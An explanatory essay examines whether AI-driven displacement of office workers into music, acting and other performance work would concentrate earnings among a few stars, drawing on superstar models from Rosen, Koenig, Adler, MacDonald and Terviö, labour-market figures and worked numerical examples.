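# Would a shift to creative and performance work concentrate earnings among a few stars?

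## What is the worry, and which jobs does it concern?

Creative and performance work covers music, acting, dance, writing, visual art and related fields, where customers pay for something a particular person made or did. A few musicians, actors and novelists earn fortunes, while most of their colleagues earn little from their art and many hold a second job. Economists call this the superstar effect, in which a small difference in talent or popularity produces a much larger difference in earnings. Sherwin Rosen modelled the mechanism in 1981. As long as few people work in these fields, the inequality mostly affects only them. It becomes a larger problem if machines take over much of the other work and many people move into these fields.

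The worry is a short chain of claims:

1. Machines take over routine work, meaning work that follows explicit, repeatable steps, whether manual or clerical.
2. People who would have done that work go into creative and performance work.
3. Rewards in creative and performance work go mostly to a few.
4. So most of the people who move earn little.

The argument could fail at more than one step. Even if pay in the arts is as unequal as it looks, the conclusion would be false if the displaced office workers became nurses instead of artists.

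### Who would move, and why

Office work in the United States is already shrinking, though it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The study estimated that white-collar employment was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend, at roughly 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million. Since April 2023, the number of these jobs has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also be contributing. Employment as a whole has not collapsed. Unemployment was 4.3% in June 2026, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is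 fine* (2026), which counted 34 million jobs in the core white-collar sectors, about 22% of the total.

The researchers attribute the gap mostly to employers hiring fewer people, rather than to layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. If that continues, the people who move will probably be mostly 22-year-olds who can't get a first accounting job and have to choose something else, and only rarely 45-year-old accountants who become musicians.

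The last wave of automation gives a reason to doubt that the 22-year-old would choose the arts. *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, by the MIT economist David Autor (2024), describes how computers displaced clerical and production work from the middle of the wage ladder. People who would once have qualified for those jobs went into food service, cleaning, security and personal care, and their arrival pushed down wages that were already low. This precedent supports only part of the worry. People did crowd into work that machines could not do, and this did lower pay, but they went into jobs that most adults can start with minimal training. Music is also open to anyone, but hardly anyone can become good at it quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Musicians and Singers* lists no formal credential or previous experience as typical requirements for entry, but it describes extensive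 training that usually begins in childhood.

Autor's essay also explains why the computers of that period could do some tasks but not others. A programmer has to write out every step of a conventional program, and people cannot write out how they tell a joke or recognise an adult's face in a baby photograph. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that we know more than we can tell. These tasks are non-routine. They include work that relies on a surgeon's judgement or a cleaner's dexterity, and nearly all work in the arts.

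AI has removed much of that barrier because it learns from examples and does not need the rules spelled out. In early 2024, Autor expected it mainly to advise human decision-makers, but AI systems now do a good deal of non-routine work themselves, including programming, illustration and songwriting. The claim that machines take over *routine* work is therefore too narrow. This weakens the usual reason for expecting people to move into the arts, because being creative does not by itself protect a job from automation.

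Some buyers may still want a person to do the work. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, uses the term "human-intrinsic" for goods that by definition require a person. Putting on a concert, for example, partly means employing human players, even if robots could play just as well. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, writes of a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on the human who provides them. Both ideas concern whom customers will pay rather than what people can do, but the two economists lean in different directions on who that will be. Trammell raises the possibility that the labour share (the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital) stays above a negligible level only because of "a few top, say, entertainers". Imas answers the complaint that not everyone can be an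 artist by writing "You don't need to be Picasso". In his view, it is enough that a worker's involvement makes a product feel as though a person made it for the customer.

Trammell's remark is about shares of income. He thinks it more likely that the labour share, including entertainers' earnings, eventually heads toward zero. He also notes that wages would still rise in absolute terms on the most straightforward model, so a performer could earn a shrinking share of total income and still live better than today.

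### How small the field is

Trammell puts US arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1% of GDP, slightly less than mining, and its wage bill at under 0.6%. Official data support both figures. YCharts' *US GDP* (2026), which republishes the official series, puts the sector's share at 1.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1% a year earlier. ALFRED's *Value Added by Industry* (2026), which reflects the September 2026 revisions, puts the sector's value added in the third quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of $324.4 billion, nearer 1.0% of a GDP of roughly $31 trillion. Employee pay, including benefits, was $170.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.58% of GDP, according to FRED's *Compensation of employees* (2025). The newer edition of that series, FRED's *Compensation of employees* (2026), puts it at $45.8 billion in 1998, or about 0.5% of GDP. The wage bill's share of GDP therefore rose by less than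 a tenth of a percentage point between 1998 and 2024.

The sector is a little larger when measured by jobs, because many of them are part-time and low-paid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Arts, Entertainment, and Recreation* gives 2.66 million employees in October 2026. Actors, musicians and singers together make up under 2% of them. The 2025 count for the sector has 25,610 actors and 21,840 musicians and singers, compared with 219,050 fitness trainers and 298,210 amusement and recreation attendants, who run rides and take tickets.

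These totals also leave out a lot of creative work. Film studios, record labels, broadcasters and publishers belong to a different sector, "information", along with telephone companies and software publishers. The compensation figure omits the earnings of the self-employed, who hold 47% of the 169,800 musician and singer jobs that the Bureau counted across all industries in 2024. The 1.1% is therefore a rough guide to scale. A generous count of everyone who earns a living from art or performance would be larger, but still a small part of the economy.

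Set against the number of people who might need somewhere to go, the field is tiny. One in ten of the 34 million white-collar workers would be 3.4 million people, more than the entire sector employs now, attendants and all. Official forecasters do not expect anything like that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth from 2.68 million wage and salary jobs in 2025 to 2.83 million in 2035, which leaves the sector at 1.6% of employment, exactly where it is today. Private health care and social assistance gains 2.2 million jobs in the same projection, more than fourteen times as many. For musicians and singers, an earlier projection has 1,800 extra jobs over the decade to 2034. (Forecasts like these would probably miss a sudden break, so they are weak evidence about a world in which AI does most office work.)

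Imas has a much wider range of jobs in mind. His relational sector includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, clergy, guides and hospitality staff, and he counts nearly 50 million US workers in its main categories. That is the right order of magnitude. Private education, private health care and social assistance, hotels and restaurants, and the arts together had about 44 million wage and salary jobs in 2025, not counting public schools. But those 44 million include hospital billing clerks and fast-food cooks, and customers probably don't value the human touch in all of those jobs. Still, even half of Imas's figure would be about nine times the size of the arts sector. People who fear a rush into the arts may therefore be picturing quite different jobs from people who expect a shift into relational work.

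### One musician, three kinds of work

Within the arts, too, the same person can do kinds of work with very different economics. The Bureau's description of the occupation includes recording in studios, playing clubs and private parties, and teaching private lessons, and a jazz pianist might do all of these.

The pianist's album is **copyable work**, which sells as copies, like films and books. Once she has recorded it, serving the millionth listener costs barely more than serving the tenth. No physical limit stops her album from reaching every jazz fan alive, and the same is true of other pianists' albums, including those by pianists who have died. A listener who slightly prefers someone else's album can play that one instead.

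On Fridays she plays a club with 120 seats. This is **venue work**, meaning live performance to an audience limited by the room and by the performer's time. At $25 a ticket, a full house brings in $3,000 before the club and the rest of the band take their shares. To earn much more per night, she needs a bigger room or a higher price, and a famous pianist can get both. But even the most famous pianist plays in only one city a night, so people elsewhere who want live jazz that night have to hear someone else.

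She teaches during the week and sometimes plays at weddings. This is **personal work**, done for one client or a small group. She charges $60 an hour and teaches 25 hours a week for 46 weeks, which brings in $69,000 a year. She could charge more if she were better known, but she could not teach many more pupils. If 500 children in a town each want an hour of piano lessons a week, the town needs 20 teachers on her schedule, however good the best one is, whereas all the children's families could stream the same album.

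The worry is therefore most plausible for recordings, less so for concerts, and least for lessons. These kinds of work affect one another, since a successful record helps a musician fill larger venues, and bands play in bars in the hope of winning a recording contract. But much paid music work is already outside the star system. Religious, civic and similar organisations provide 35% of musician and singer jobs, compared with 14% for performing arts companies and spectator sports. A church organist, for example, plays for a small, local audience and doesn't compete with recording stars for the job.

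### Mean, median and top share

"Most earn little" and "a few earn nearly everything" are different claims, and checking them requires different measures. Suppose ten musicians earn $5,000, $8,000, $10,000, $12,000, $15,000, $20,000, $25,000, $30,000, $75,000 and $800,000 from music in a year. The total is $1 million, so the **mean**, the total divided by the number of people, is $100,000. Nine of the ten earn less than that. The **median**, the point with half the group above it and half below, is $17,500, midway between the fifth and sixth musicians' earnings. The **top share** is the fraction of all earnings that goes to the highest earners. Here the top 10% is one musician, who earns 80% of the total.

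These measures need not move together:

| What happens | Mean | Median | Top 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100,000 | $17,500 | 80% |
| The star's earnings double | $180,000 | $17,500 | 89% |
| Everyone's earnings halve | $50,000 | $8,750 | 80% |
| The other nine each earn $20,000 more from lessons | $118,000 | $37,500 | 68% |

The worry is that top earners will take a large share of the total while the median worker earns little. Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the other. For example, if a star's earnings doubled and nobody else's changed, concentration would rise without making anyone poorer, whereas halving every musician's earnings would leave the typical musician much worse off without changing the top share.

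A mean wage well above the median is a quick sign that a few high earners are pulling up the average. In the Bureau's 2025 figures for the arts sector, actors had a median wage of $22.75 an hour and a mean of $36.03, a gap of 58%. The gap was 27% for musicians and singers, with a median of $50.22 and a mean of $63.74, and 3% for amusement attendants, with a median of $15.00 and a mean of $15.41.

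Those comfortable-looking musicians' wages are hourly, and the Bureau publishes no annual figure because so much of the work is intermittent. At $50 an hour, a musician who works six hours a week earns about $15,000 a year. The pay survey also leaves out the self-employed. It covered 36,180 musician and singer jobs nationwide in May 2025, according to Wagedex's *Musicians and Singers Pay*, about a fifth of the 169,800 in the Bureau's broader count for 2024. It probably misses both the bandleader who fills arenas through her own company and the guitarist who plays two weddings a month, so a wage survey is a poor guide to the highest and lowest earnings. Tax records, box-office receipts and royalty payments show these better.

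## How can a small difference in talent become a large difference in pay?

Long before sound recording, Adam Smith gave two reasons for the "exorbitant rewards" of actors, opera singers and opera dancers (*The Wealth of Nations*, 1776, Book I, Chapter X). Their talents were rare and beautiful, and respectable people despised anyone who used them to earn a living, so the pay had to make up for the disgrace as well as the training. If the prejudice faded, Smith wrote, more people would take up the work and competition would quickly reduce their pay, because such talents were "by no means so rare as is imagined".

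The prejudice has mostly faded, and many more people now sing for money, but the best-paid singers earn far more than anyone did in Smith's day. His explanation considers how many people can sing and are willing to do it for a living, but leaves out the size of the audience.

Alfred Marshall came closer a century later in *Principles of Economics* (online at Econlib). He observed that moderately good oil paintings had never been so cheap, nor first-rate ones so expensive, and that businessmen of average ability were similarly falling behind exceptional ones. He attributed this to growing wealth and better communication. A rich client with a fortune at stake will pay almost anything for the best barrister, and rich buyers also bid up the price of the best painters and musicians. Better communication let a gifted businessman direct operations over a much larger area. Singers benefited from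 the growing wealth, but better communication did not help them reach more listeners. The soprano Elizabeth Billington reportedly earned £10,000 in one season at the start of the nineteenth century, and Marshall did not expect later singers to earn much more as long as only a limited number of people could hear a human voice.

Recording and broadcasting removed that limit. But a large potential audience doesn't by itself explain why listeners spend most of their money on a few singers rather than spreading it over hundreds who are almost as good.

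### Rosen's explanation

Sherwin Rosen started from this puzzle in 1981. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement 2002) quotes his remark that first-rank performers earn far more than second-rank ones, although most consumers "would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences". Rosen's answer combines **imperfect substitution**, where several mediocre performances do not make up for one excellent one, with **joint consumption**, where one performance can serve many people at little extra cost per person. Imperfect substitution raises the price a better performer can charge, and joint consumption lets her charge it to more people.

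To get the price, Rosen assumed that a listener's enjoyment is the number of performances multiplied by the quality of each. As Schulze, in *Superstars*, explains, he also assumed that every performance costs the listener something besides the ticket, such as time. Suppose an evening out costs $20 in time and travel, and the market settles at $5 per unit of quality, counting the ticket and the evening together. A concert of quality 8 is then worth $40 in total, so the ticket sells for $20. A concert of quality 10 is worth $50, so the ticket sells for $30. Quality has risen by 25% and the ticket price by 50%. At quality 4 the concert is worth only what the evening costs, and the singer can't charge anything. In symbols, the ticket price is

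p = vz − s

where z is quality, v is the full cost per unit of quality and s is the fixed cost of attending. Rosen's own example was a surgeon who saves 10% more lives than his colleagues. Most patients would pay him a premium of more than 10%.

The higher price also changes how many people a performer wants to serve. At $30 a ticket it may be worth hiring a bigger hall or adding a second night, when at $10 it would not be. Singing to 1,000 people takes little more effort than singing to 250, so the larger audience is mostly extra income. With some invented audience sizes, three singers might compare like this:

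| Quality | Ticket price | Audience | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $10 | 250 | $2,500 |
| 8 | $20 | 500 | $10,000 |
| 10 | $30 | 1,000 | $30,000 |

The best singer, with a quality of 10, is 25% better than the middle one, with a quality of 8, and earns three times as much. Going from quality 6 to 8 adds $7,500 to a singer's earnings, while going from 8 to 10 adds $20,000. Economists call earnings like these **convex** in talent, because each equal step in talent adds more than the one before.

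In live performance, crowding eventually limits the audience. People at the back of a stadium see and hear less, and Rosen remarked that a moderate-sized hall is a better place for a concert than Yankee Stadium. At some point another row of seats makes the concert worse for the others, or costs more than it brings in, and the remaining listeners have to hear someone else. Extra listeners don't make a recording any worse. In the simplest version of Rosen's model, the best recording artist therefore serves the entire market, and only the possibility that the second-best will undercut her holds down her price.

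That extreme version plainly doesn't match real markets. Schulze points out that it would leave room for only a handful of rock bands and two or three film stars of each sex. People disagree about who is best, and even those who agree get bored with hearing the same voice. Rosen deliberately left out both facts to keep the model simple, so its single winner is a limiting case. How close a real market comes to it depends partly on how varied people's tastes are.

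### Matching the best performers with the biggest stages

In Rosen's model, performers choose how large an audience to serve. Economists have since built "assignment" models, in which stages of different sizes already exist and their owners compete to hire performers. A stage can be a theatre, a television station or a big-budget film. Much of this work was about chief executives, with companies in place of stages. In *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, the economists Gabaix and Landier credit Marko Terviö with first using an assignment model to explain CEO pay.

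Suppose one concert hall has 10,000 seats and another has 1,000. Anna's singing is worth $50 a seat and Beth's is worth $45. Hiring Anna instead of Beth would bring in an extra $50,000 at the big hall but only $5,000 at the small one, so each owner would pay up to that much more for her. The big hall's owner therefore outbids the small hall's for Anna, and her pay exceeds Beth's by somewhere between $5,000 and $50,000.

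With many singers and halls, competition from close rivals narrows that range. Each singer then earns more than the next-best singer by the amount her slightly greater talent adds to revenue at her own hall. Now suppose the big hall installs cameras and reaches 100,000 people who will pay the same prices. Anna is then worth up to $500,000 more than Beth to the hall's owner, although she is still only 11% better.

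Gabaix and Landier estimated that replacing the 250th most talented CEO with the most talented one would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, yet the top CEO earns over 500% more. *CEOs and the economics of superstars*, Gabaix's 2022 slides for the Nobel Symposium on Inequality, gives dollar values for 2004. The 250th-largest company was worth about $25 billion and paid its CEO $8.3 million. A 0.016% gain would be worth about $4 million to that company, far less than the extra $44 million or so that the top CEO earns. The gain would cover the extra pay at a company worth $275 billion or more.

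Gabaix and Landier inferred that figure from pay and company size rather than measuring CEOs' talent directly, and they assumed that companies compete freely for CEOs. Critics of executive pay argue that many CEOs can in effect set their own pay because boards are weak. If so, pay is a poor measure of talent. The calculation shows only that a tiny difference in talent could justify a large difference in pay.

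### How scale changes the top share

Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, applied the assignment model to entertainers, and his version leads to a simple formula for how unequal their pay will be. It uses the following quantities:

- **t** is a performer's talent, and **s** is the size of the stage.
- **β** (beta) measures how widely talent is spread, and **α** (alpha) measures how widely stage sizes are spread. A performer at the boundary of the top fraction p of the field has talent p^(−β) and a stage of size p^(−α), counting the lowest talent and the smallest stage as 1.
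- **φ** (phi) measures how hard it is to operate at a large scale. A lower φ means that large audiences are easier to serve.
- **π** (pi) is the price of a unit of entertainment, not the number 3.14.

A stage of size s with a performer of talent t brings in

revenue = π(st)^(1/φ)

The best performer gets the biggest stage, the second-best gets the next biggest, and so on. So a performer at rank p has st = p^(−(α+β)), and the revenue at that rank is πp^(−(α+β)/φ). Competition among stages gives performers a constant fraction of this, β/(α+β), if one ignores the small fixed amount that the least talented performer earns. Pay therefore falls with rank exactly as revenue does. Rearranging to find what share of performers earn more than some amount w gives

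share earning above w ∝ w^(−φ/(α+β))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is a Pareto distribution, and φ/(α+β) is its **Pareto exponent**, which describes how fast high earners thin out as earnings rise. With an exponent of 2, doubling the threshold leaves a quarter as many people above it. With an exponent of 1.2, it leaves about 44% as many, so very high earners are much more common.

The exponent also gives the top share. Call it k. The performer at rank p earns p^(−1/k) times the lowest pay. Adding up pay from the very top down to a fraction q of the field (an integral) gives the lowest pay times q^(1−1/k)/(1−1/k). For the whole field q is 1, so the total is the lowest pay divided by (1−1/k). Dividing the first sum by the second leaves q^(1−1/k), and for the top 1% this is

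top 1% share = 0.01^(1−1/k)

The formula works only with an exponent above one. At 0.9 it would give the top 1% about 167% of all earnings, which is impossible. With an exponent of one or less, the sum of earnings grows without limit as ever higher earners are included. A real field has a finite number of people, so its total is finite, but that total would depend heavily on what the one or two highest earners happened to make that year.

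Suppose α+β is 0.6, and technology then makes large audiences easier and easier to serve:

| φ | Revenue when stage × talent doubles | Pareto exponent | Top 1% share | Pay at the top-1% mark, compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 2 | 10% | 7 times |
| 0.9 | 2.2 times | 1.5 | about 22% | 14 times |
| 0.72 | 2.6 times | 1.2 | about 46% | 26 times |

Talent is the same in every row. Performers need hardly differ in talent to produce these gaps in pay, because the exponent depends only on the sum of α and β. If β is 0.02 and α is 0.58, a performer at the top-1% mark is just 8% more talented than the median performer but still earns 7, 14 or 26 times as much. In that case, nearly all of the inequality in pay comes from the inequality in stages.

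With those values, performers receive only β/(α+β), or about 3%, of the revenue, and the owners of the stages keep the rest. When performers are nearly interchangeable, a theatre owner can pay the best one little more than the next and keep the difference. So in this model, small differences in talent can produce very unequal pay without making performers as a group rich. This part of the model fits CEOs better than headline musicians. A company exists before its next CEO arrives, but a singer with millions of fans can hire a different stadium and the fans would follow her. Rosen's version, where performers set the size of their own audience, probably fits her better.

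Nobody can check Koenig's assumption that talent follows a Pareto distribution, but the assumption matters less than it might seem. Gabaix and Landier use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the highest values in a group, to show that near the top of almost any standard distribution, the gaps between neighbours follow roughly the same kind of formula. In their CEO calibration, pay has no ceiling even though talent does. A CEO who is half as far from the talent ceiling as another earns about 41% more, however close to it both are.

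### Who loses when audiences grow

In Koenig's model, whether the typical performer ends up worse off depends on π, the price of entertainment. When φ falls, every performer above the very bottom can serve a larger audience and would earn more if the price stayed the same. But stars now supply much more entertainment, so the price falls. Stars gain more from the larger audience than they lose from the lower price, but an average performer can easily lose more than they gain.

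Suppose φ falls from 1.2 to 0.9, the price π falls by 30%, and nobody leaves the field. Pay at the top-0.01% mark more than triples, pay at the top-1% mark rises by about 51%, and median pay falls by about 21%. Everyone below roughly the top 12% earns less. If π falls by only 5%, median pay rises by about 7%. The top 1% share rises from 10% to 22% in both cases. How far π falls depends on demand. If people respond to cheaper entertainment by consuming a lot more of it, the price need not fall far.

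Performers in Koenig's model can also quit. They leave when their pay drops below their outside option, the best income available to them elsewhere. So when the price falls far enough, the model predicts more very high earners, fewer in the middle, and fewer performers overall. **Scale-related technical change**, Koenig's term for technology that lets one performer serve a larger audience, would then drive out people who were earning a reasonable living.

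Michele Boldrin and David Levine, whose theory Clement describes, predict a different sequence. In their model, cheaper copying at first raises all entertainers' wages at the same rate. Later, further growth in copying capacity crowds out the least efficient entertainers, and eventually the star takes the whole market. If they are right, ordinary musicians could benefit from a new medium for years before it starts to hurt them, so early experience with a technology would be a poor guide to its eventual effect.

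### Which assumptions the result needs

Imperfect substitution may be less important than Rosen thought. Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, argues that Rosen's model does not require it, and that earnings are convex in talent because more talented people sell more. In the concert example above, the $20 ticket for quality 8 and the $30 ticket for quality 10 both work out at $5 per unit of quality once the evening's cost is included, so at those prices listeners have no reason to prefer either concert and the two are perfect substitutes. The better singer earns more because she can charge more *and* finds it worthwhile to serve more people. Some of this disagreement is about words, since Schulze uses "imperfect substitution" for the fixed cost of attending, which makes the better ticket more than proportionally expensive. But Perri is right that stars can emerge even when listeners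 are willing to hear mediocre singers.

Joint consumption is not strictly necessary either. *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars* (Perri 2012) models a market in which each additional customer costs a seller more to serve than the last, and no seller is big enough to influence prices. Its numerical example has 75 ordinary sellers and five stars whose product is five times as good. An ordinary seller charges $1, sells half a unit and takes in $0.50. A star charges $5, sells 2.5 units and takes in $12.50. The stars are 6.25% of sellers and receive 62.5% of the revenue.

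Concentrated earnings alone therefore do not prove that Rosen's mechanism is at work, because a field in which a few people are much better than everyone else would look similar. But Perri's stars are five times as good as their rivals, and revenue in his example rises with the square of quality, so a seller who is 10% better would earn only 21% more. The low cost of serving more buyers is still what turns a small difference in talent into a large difference in pay, and that is the surprising part of Rosen's theory.

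Moshe Adler objected, as Perri also reports, that if two singers were nearly equally good and each could serve the whole market, they would compete until the price was barely above the cost of production. The slightly better singer might win almost every customer and still make hardly any profit.

It depends on the size of the market. Say an album costs $100,000 to record and nothing to copy, every listener buys one album, and everyone values the better of two albums at 5 cents more than the other. With a million listeners, the runner-up could break even by selling to all of them at 10 cents, so the better singer can charge at most 15 cents. Her profit is $50,000. With 100 million listeners the runner-up could break even at a tenth of a cent. The better singer can then charge only 5.1 cents, but her profit is $5 million. Adler's objection is therefore strong for a local market and much weaker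 for a global one, provided that listeners notice the difference and agree about it. If they don't, the 5 cents disappears and so does the profit. (Adler's own theory of stardom relies on fame instead of talent.)

Rosen wrongly conjectured that when buyers differ from one another, the *price* of a performance must also be convex in quality, so that each extra unit of quality costs more than the previous one. The price can also flatten out towards the top. People who know little about an art form give up more besides the ticket price, such as the time it takes to appreciate what they are hearing, so a steep rise in price puts them off less. When prices rise ever more steeply with quality, these novices go to the stars and the connoisseurs settle for lower quality. Connoisseurs go to the greatest talents when prices flatten out. Which happens depends on how many buyers and artists of each kind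 there are. Average performers can still earn far less than stars when prices flatten out, because earnings are price times audience. If tickets go from $10 to $18 to $22 while audiences go from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000, the price is flattening but revenue still goes from $1,000 to $18,000 to $220,000.

It is hard to test directly whether small differences in talent lead to large differences in pay, because the test requires a measure of talent. Schulze describes an attempt by William Hamlen, who measured the talent of 115 singers active in the US record market between 1955 and 1987 by the harmonic content of their voices. Better voices sold more records, but sales rose less than proportionally with voice quality, the opposite of what Rosen predicted. Schulze doesn't think this settles much, since charm, lyrics and stage presence also matter. Bob Dylan's record sales, for example, didn't come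 from the harmonic content of his voice. Koenig avoids having to measure talent by using the arrival of television to study what happens when audiences grow and talent stays roughly the same.

### Where the effect disappears

In the model, pay becomes very unequal only when stages or audiences differ greatly in size and buyers care which performer they get. The jazz pianist's three jobs (recording, playing clubs and teaching) meet these conditions to very different degrees.

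The effect should be strongest for copyable work like her album, because the largest audience can be millions of times the smallest. But it applies only to the people listeners choose the album for. The session bassist on a hit record has the same audience as the star, yet if twenty other bassists could have played the part equally well, the producer has no reason to pay him more than the usual fee. More generally, Koenig argues that superstar effects arise only where talent is varied and individual, and matter little or not at all where one person can easily replace another.

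The effect exists in venue work, but the number of seats and nights limits it. Her club holds 120 people, while a stadium might hold 50,000. A star who fills 50,000 seats on 50 nights a year serves 2.5 million people, so a country that buys 100 million concert tickets a year would need at least 40 performers like her. Most such countries would need far more, because few acts can fill a stadium and not everyone lives near one. Amplification and giant screens make large concerts more bearable, which lowers φ and moves live music somewhat closer to the economics of recordings.

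Her lessons are personal work, where the effect almost vanishes. Every piano teacher has the same stage, one pupil for one hour, so α is close to zero. Suppose φ is 1 and β is 0.1, which makes a teacher at the top-1% mark about 48% better than the median teacher. The Pareto exponent is then 10, and the top 1% of teachers receive about 1.6% of all earnings. If the median teacher charges $60 an hour, the one at the top-1% mark charges about $89, which is also 48% more, so the difference in talent is not magnified. Teachers also keep all of the revenue, because no owner of a scarce stage can take a share. If the same difference in talent came with a wide spread of stages, so that α was 0.5, and φ was 0.9, the teacher at the top-1% mark would earn almost 14 times as much as the median.

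Gabaix's slides also describe nurses, school teachers and construction workers as having small stakes and "no scope for scaling". He points to an exception, though. Wealthy people hire the best divorce lawyers and surgeons and buy the best works of art, so high pay in one part of the economy spreads to the people who serve the rich. A portrait painter, like a piano teacher, has one client at a time. But when one possible client can pay $2,000 and another can pay $2 million, a rich client can raise the painter's pay as a large hall raises a performer's. Personal work therefore produces stars wherever clients' wealth is unequal enough and each client wants the best. Ordinary piano lessons are unlikely to produce them, because most families can pay similar amounts and don't need the best teacher in the country.

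A piano teacher can also move from personal work to selling copies without changing her subject, by filming her lessons and selling the course. She then competes with every other filmed piano course in her language. Her in-person lessons are protected from that competition only because families want someone to listen to their child play and notice the wrong notes, which a recording can't do.

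## Is it talent that is scarce, or fame?

Rosen's and Koenig's models assume that some performers are better than others and that buyers can tell who they are. If buyers can't easily tell, or if they care about something besides ability, a few people could earn fortunes even though many others in their field are just as good. In *Superstars & Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) asks how much of the scarcity of talent is intrinsic and how much comes from a failure to discover it. The answer matters to aspiring musicians because practice alone can't make them famous, even if it makes them as good as the stars.

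### Four explanations of stardom

In Rosen's account, top ability is rare, and a star's earnings are limited by her lead over the next-best performer. Adler (2005) points out in *Stardom and Talent* that if several singers were equally good, the threat of being undercut would keep the star from earning more than the least any of her rivals could make in another job.

Adler thinks that many people have enough talent to be stars. His theory, first published in 1985, starts from the idea that the more people know about an artist, the more they enjoy the art. They learn by listening, talking to friends and reading, and the talking and reading are much easier if the artist is already popular. So listeners prefer artists whom other people already listen to.

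This keeps rivals from undercutting Adler's star. Suppose two singers, Clara and Dina, are equally good. A listener would get $10 of enjoyment from either one's album, plus 50 cents for each friend who also knows the singer. Nine of her friends know Clara and one knows Dina. Clara's album is therefore worth $14.50 to her and Dina's is worth $10.50, so even if Dina gives hers away, Clara can charge just under $4.

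Clara's head start can be pure luck. Artists also try to gain one by going on talk shows, bribing disc jockeys or buying copies of their own books. Lex Borghans and Loek Groot objected that rivals would spend so much on promotion that stardom would lose its value. Adler replied that when there are many rivals, each has only a small chance of winning and so spends little. If 100 equally good singers compete for a prize of $10 million, none should spend more than $100,000, and the winner keeps at least $9.9 million after promotion. This answers the objection for the star, but if all 100 spend $100,000, their spending equals the prize and singers as a group gain nothing.

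In Glenn MacDonald's 1988 model, performers again differ in talent, but audiences have to learn who has it. As Schulze describes it, each newcomer gives a good or bad performance, and those who did well once are more likely to do well again. Newcomers with bad reviews leave for other work. Those with good reviews draw bigger crowds at higher prices, because the audience takes less of a risk.

MacDonald's model has two periods, but the sorting is easier to see with three performances. Suppose 1,000 people enter, 100 of them gifted. The gifted perform well 90% of the time and the others 30% of the time, and anyone who performs badly gets a bad review and quits. After three performances, 73 gifted people and 24 others are left. A survivor has a 75% chance of performing well the next time, compared with 36% for a newcomer. About 90% of the entrants have quit, including 27 of the gifted ones.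 One unlucky night can therefore end one artist's career while an equally gifted artist continues, although Adler describes MacDonald's model as one in which equally talented artists do equally well.

The fourth explanation is that trying people out costs too much. *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö 2009) considers industries where talent is revealed only on the job, and then to everyone. Newcomers can't afford to pay for their own trial, and they can't commit to working for low pay later in return for one. Employers therefore bid too much for people whose talent is already known and try out too few newcomers.

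Suppose studios make 100 films a year, each with one lead actor. An actor's talent is the revenue he adds to a film, and it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. Nobody knows the figure until his first film comes out, and after that he can make up to eight more, one a year. A newcomer adds $50,000 on average, so studios rehire anyone who adds more than that. The industry would make better films in the long run if it dropped everyone below $75,000, because one newcomer in four will add more than that and then make eight more films. But no studio wants to pay to try out newcomers when a rival can hire the talented ones it finds.

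If newcomers could pay for their first role, they would accept $25,000 less than they could earn elsewhere, in the hope of becoming stars. Studios would then try more of them:

| | Newcomers can't pay for a trial | Newcomers can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Films that go to newcomers each year | 20 | 33 |
| Average talent per film | $70,000 | $75,000 |
| Known actors who add more than $90,000 | 16 | 27 |
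| What the best actor earns above his outside option | $50,000 | $25,000 |

People are equally talented in both columns. The best actor earns twice as much in the first because fewer people have had the chance to show they are as good as he is.

Trials can be expensive. MCA Records spent $2.2 million making and marketing the first album of the singer Carly Hennessy, which sold 378 copies in its first three months. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) describes this case and cites an estimate that major labels lose money on 90% of the artists they sign. If a typical signing cost $500,000, a label would spend $5 million for each profitable artist.

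These explanations make different predictions about equally able performers and about what would happen if more of them arrived:

| | What is scarce | Two equally able performers | Effect of many able newcomers on stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosen | Top ability | Neither can charge much more than the other | Closer rivals push their pay down |
| Adler | Fame | One can be rich and the other unknown | Little, since fans stay where other fans are |
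| MacDonald | A good track record | They do equally well if their early reviews match | Small at first, until some newcomers build a record |
| Terviö | Tested ability | The tested one earns more | Little, unless someone pays to try them out |

### Trying to measure talent

Hamlen's comparison of singers' voices with their record sales, which went against Rosen's prediction, is also relevant to the other theories. He found that voice quality mattered more for singles than for albums, and that success with singles carried over to albums. Schulze takes this as support for MacDonald, since listeners seem to use the single to test the singer. Adler thinks it doesn't settle the question, because a hit single also shows that a singer is popular, which in his theory is reason enough to buy the album.

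Kee Chung and Raymond Cox counted how many gold records each performer earned between 1958 and 1989, without measuring talent. The counts matched a formula in which a fraction 1/(i(i+1)) of the performers have exactly i gold records, so half have one, a sixth have two, and a tenth have ten or more. This pattern arises if buyers copy each other, usually picking a record with a probability proportional to the number of people who already own it and occasionally picking one that nobody has bought. Chung and Cox concluded that stars need only be lucky. Schulze objects that buyers who look for quality, but like some variety and disagree a little about what is good, could produce the same pattern. He is right, and the objection applies to any attempt to infer the cause of stardom from the shape of the distribution.

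Sport offers better measures of talent. Adler cites a study of Italian football in which Claudio Lucifora and Rob Simmons found that players' pay was more skewed than their talent. They attributed this to fans preferring famous players to equally good but less famous ones. The comparison with art isn't exact. Adler suspects that artists differ less in talent than athletes do, because an artist can choose a style that suits her, whereas all footballers have to play the same game.

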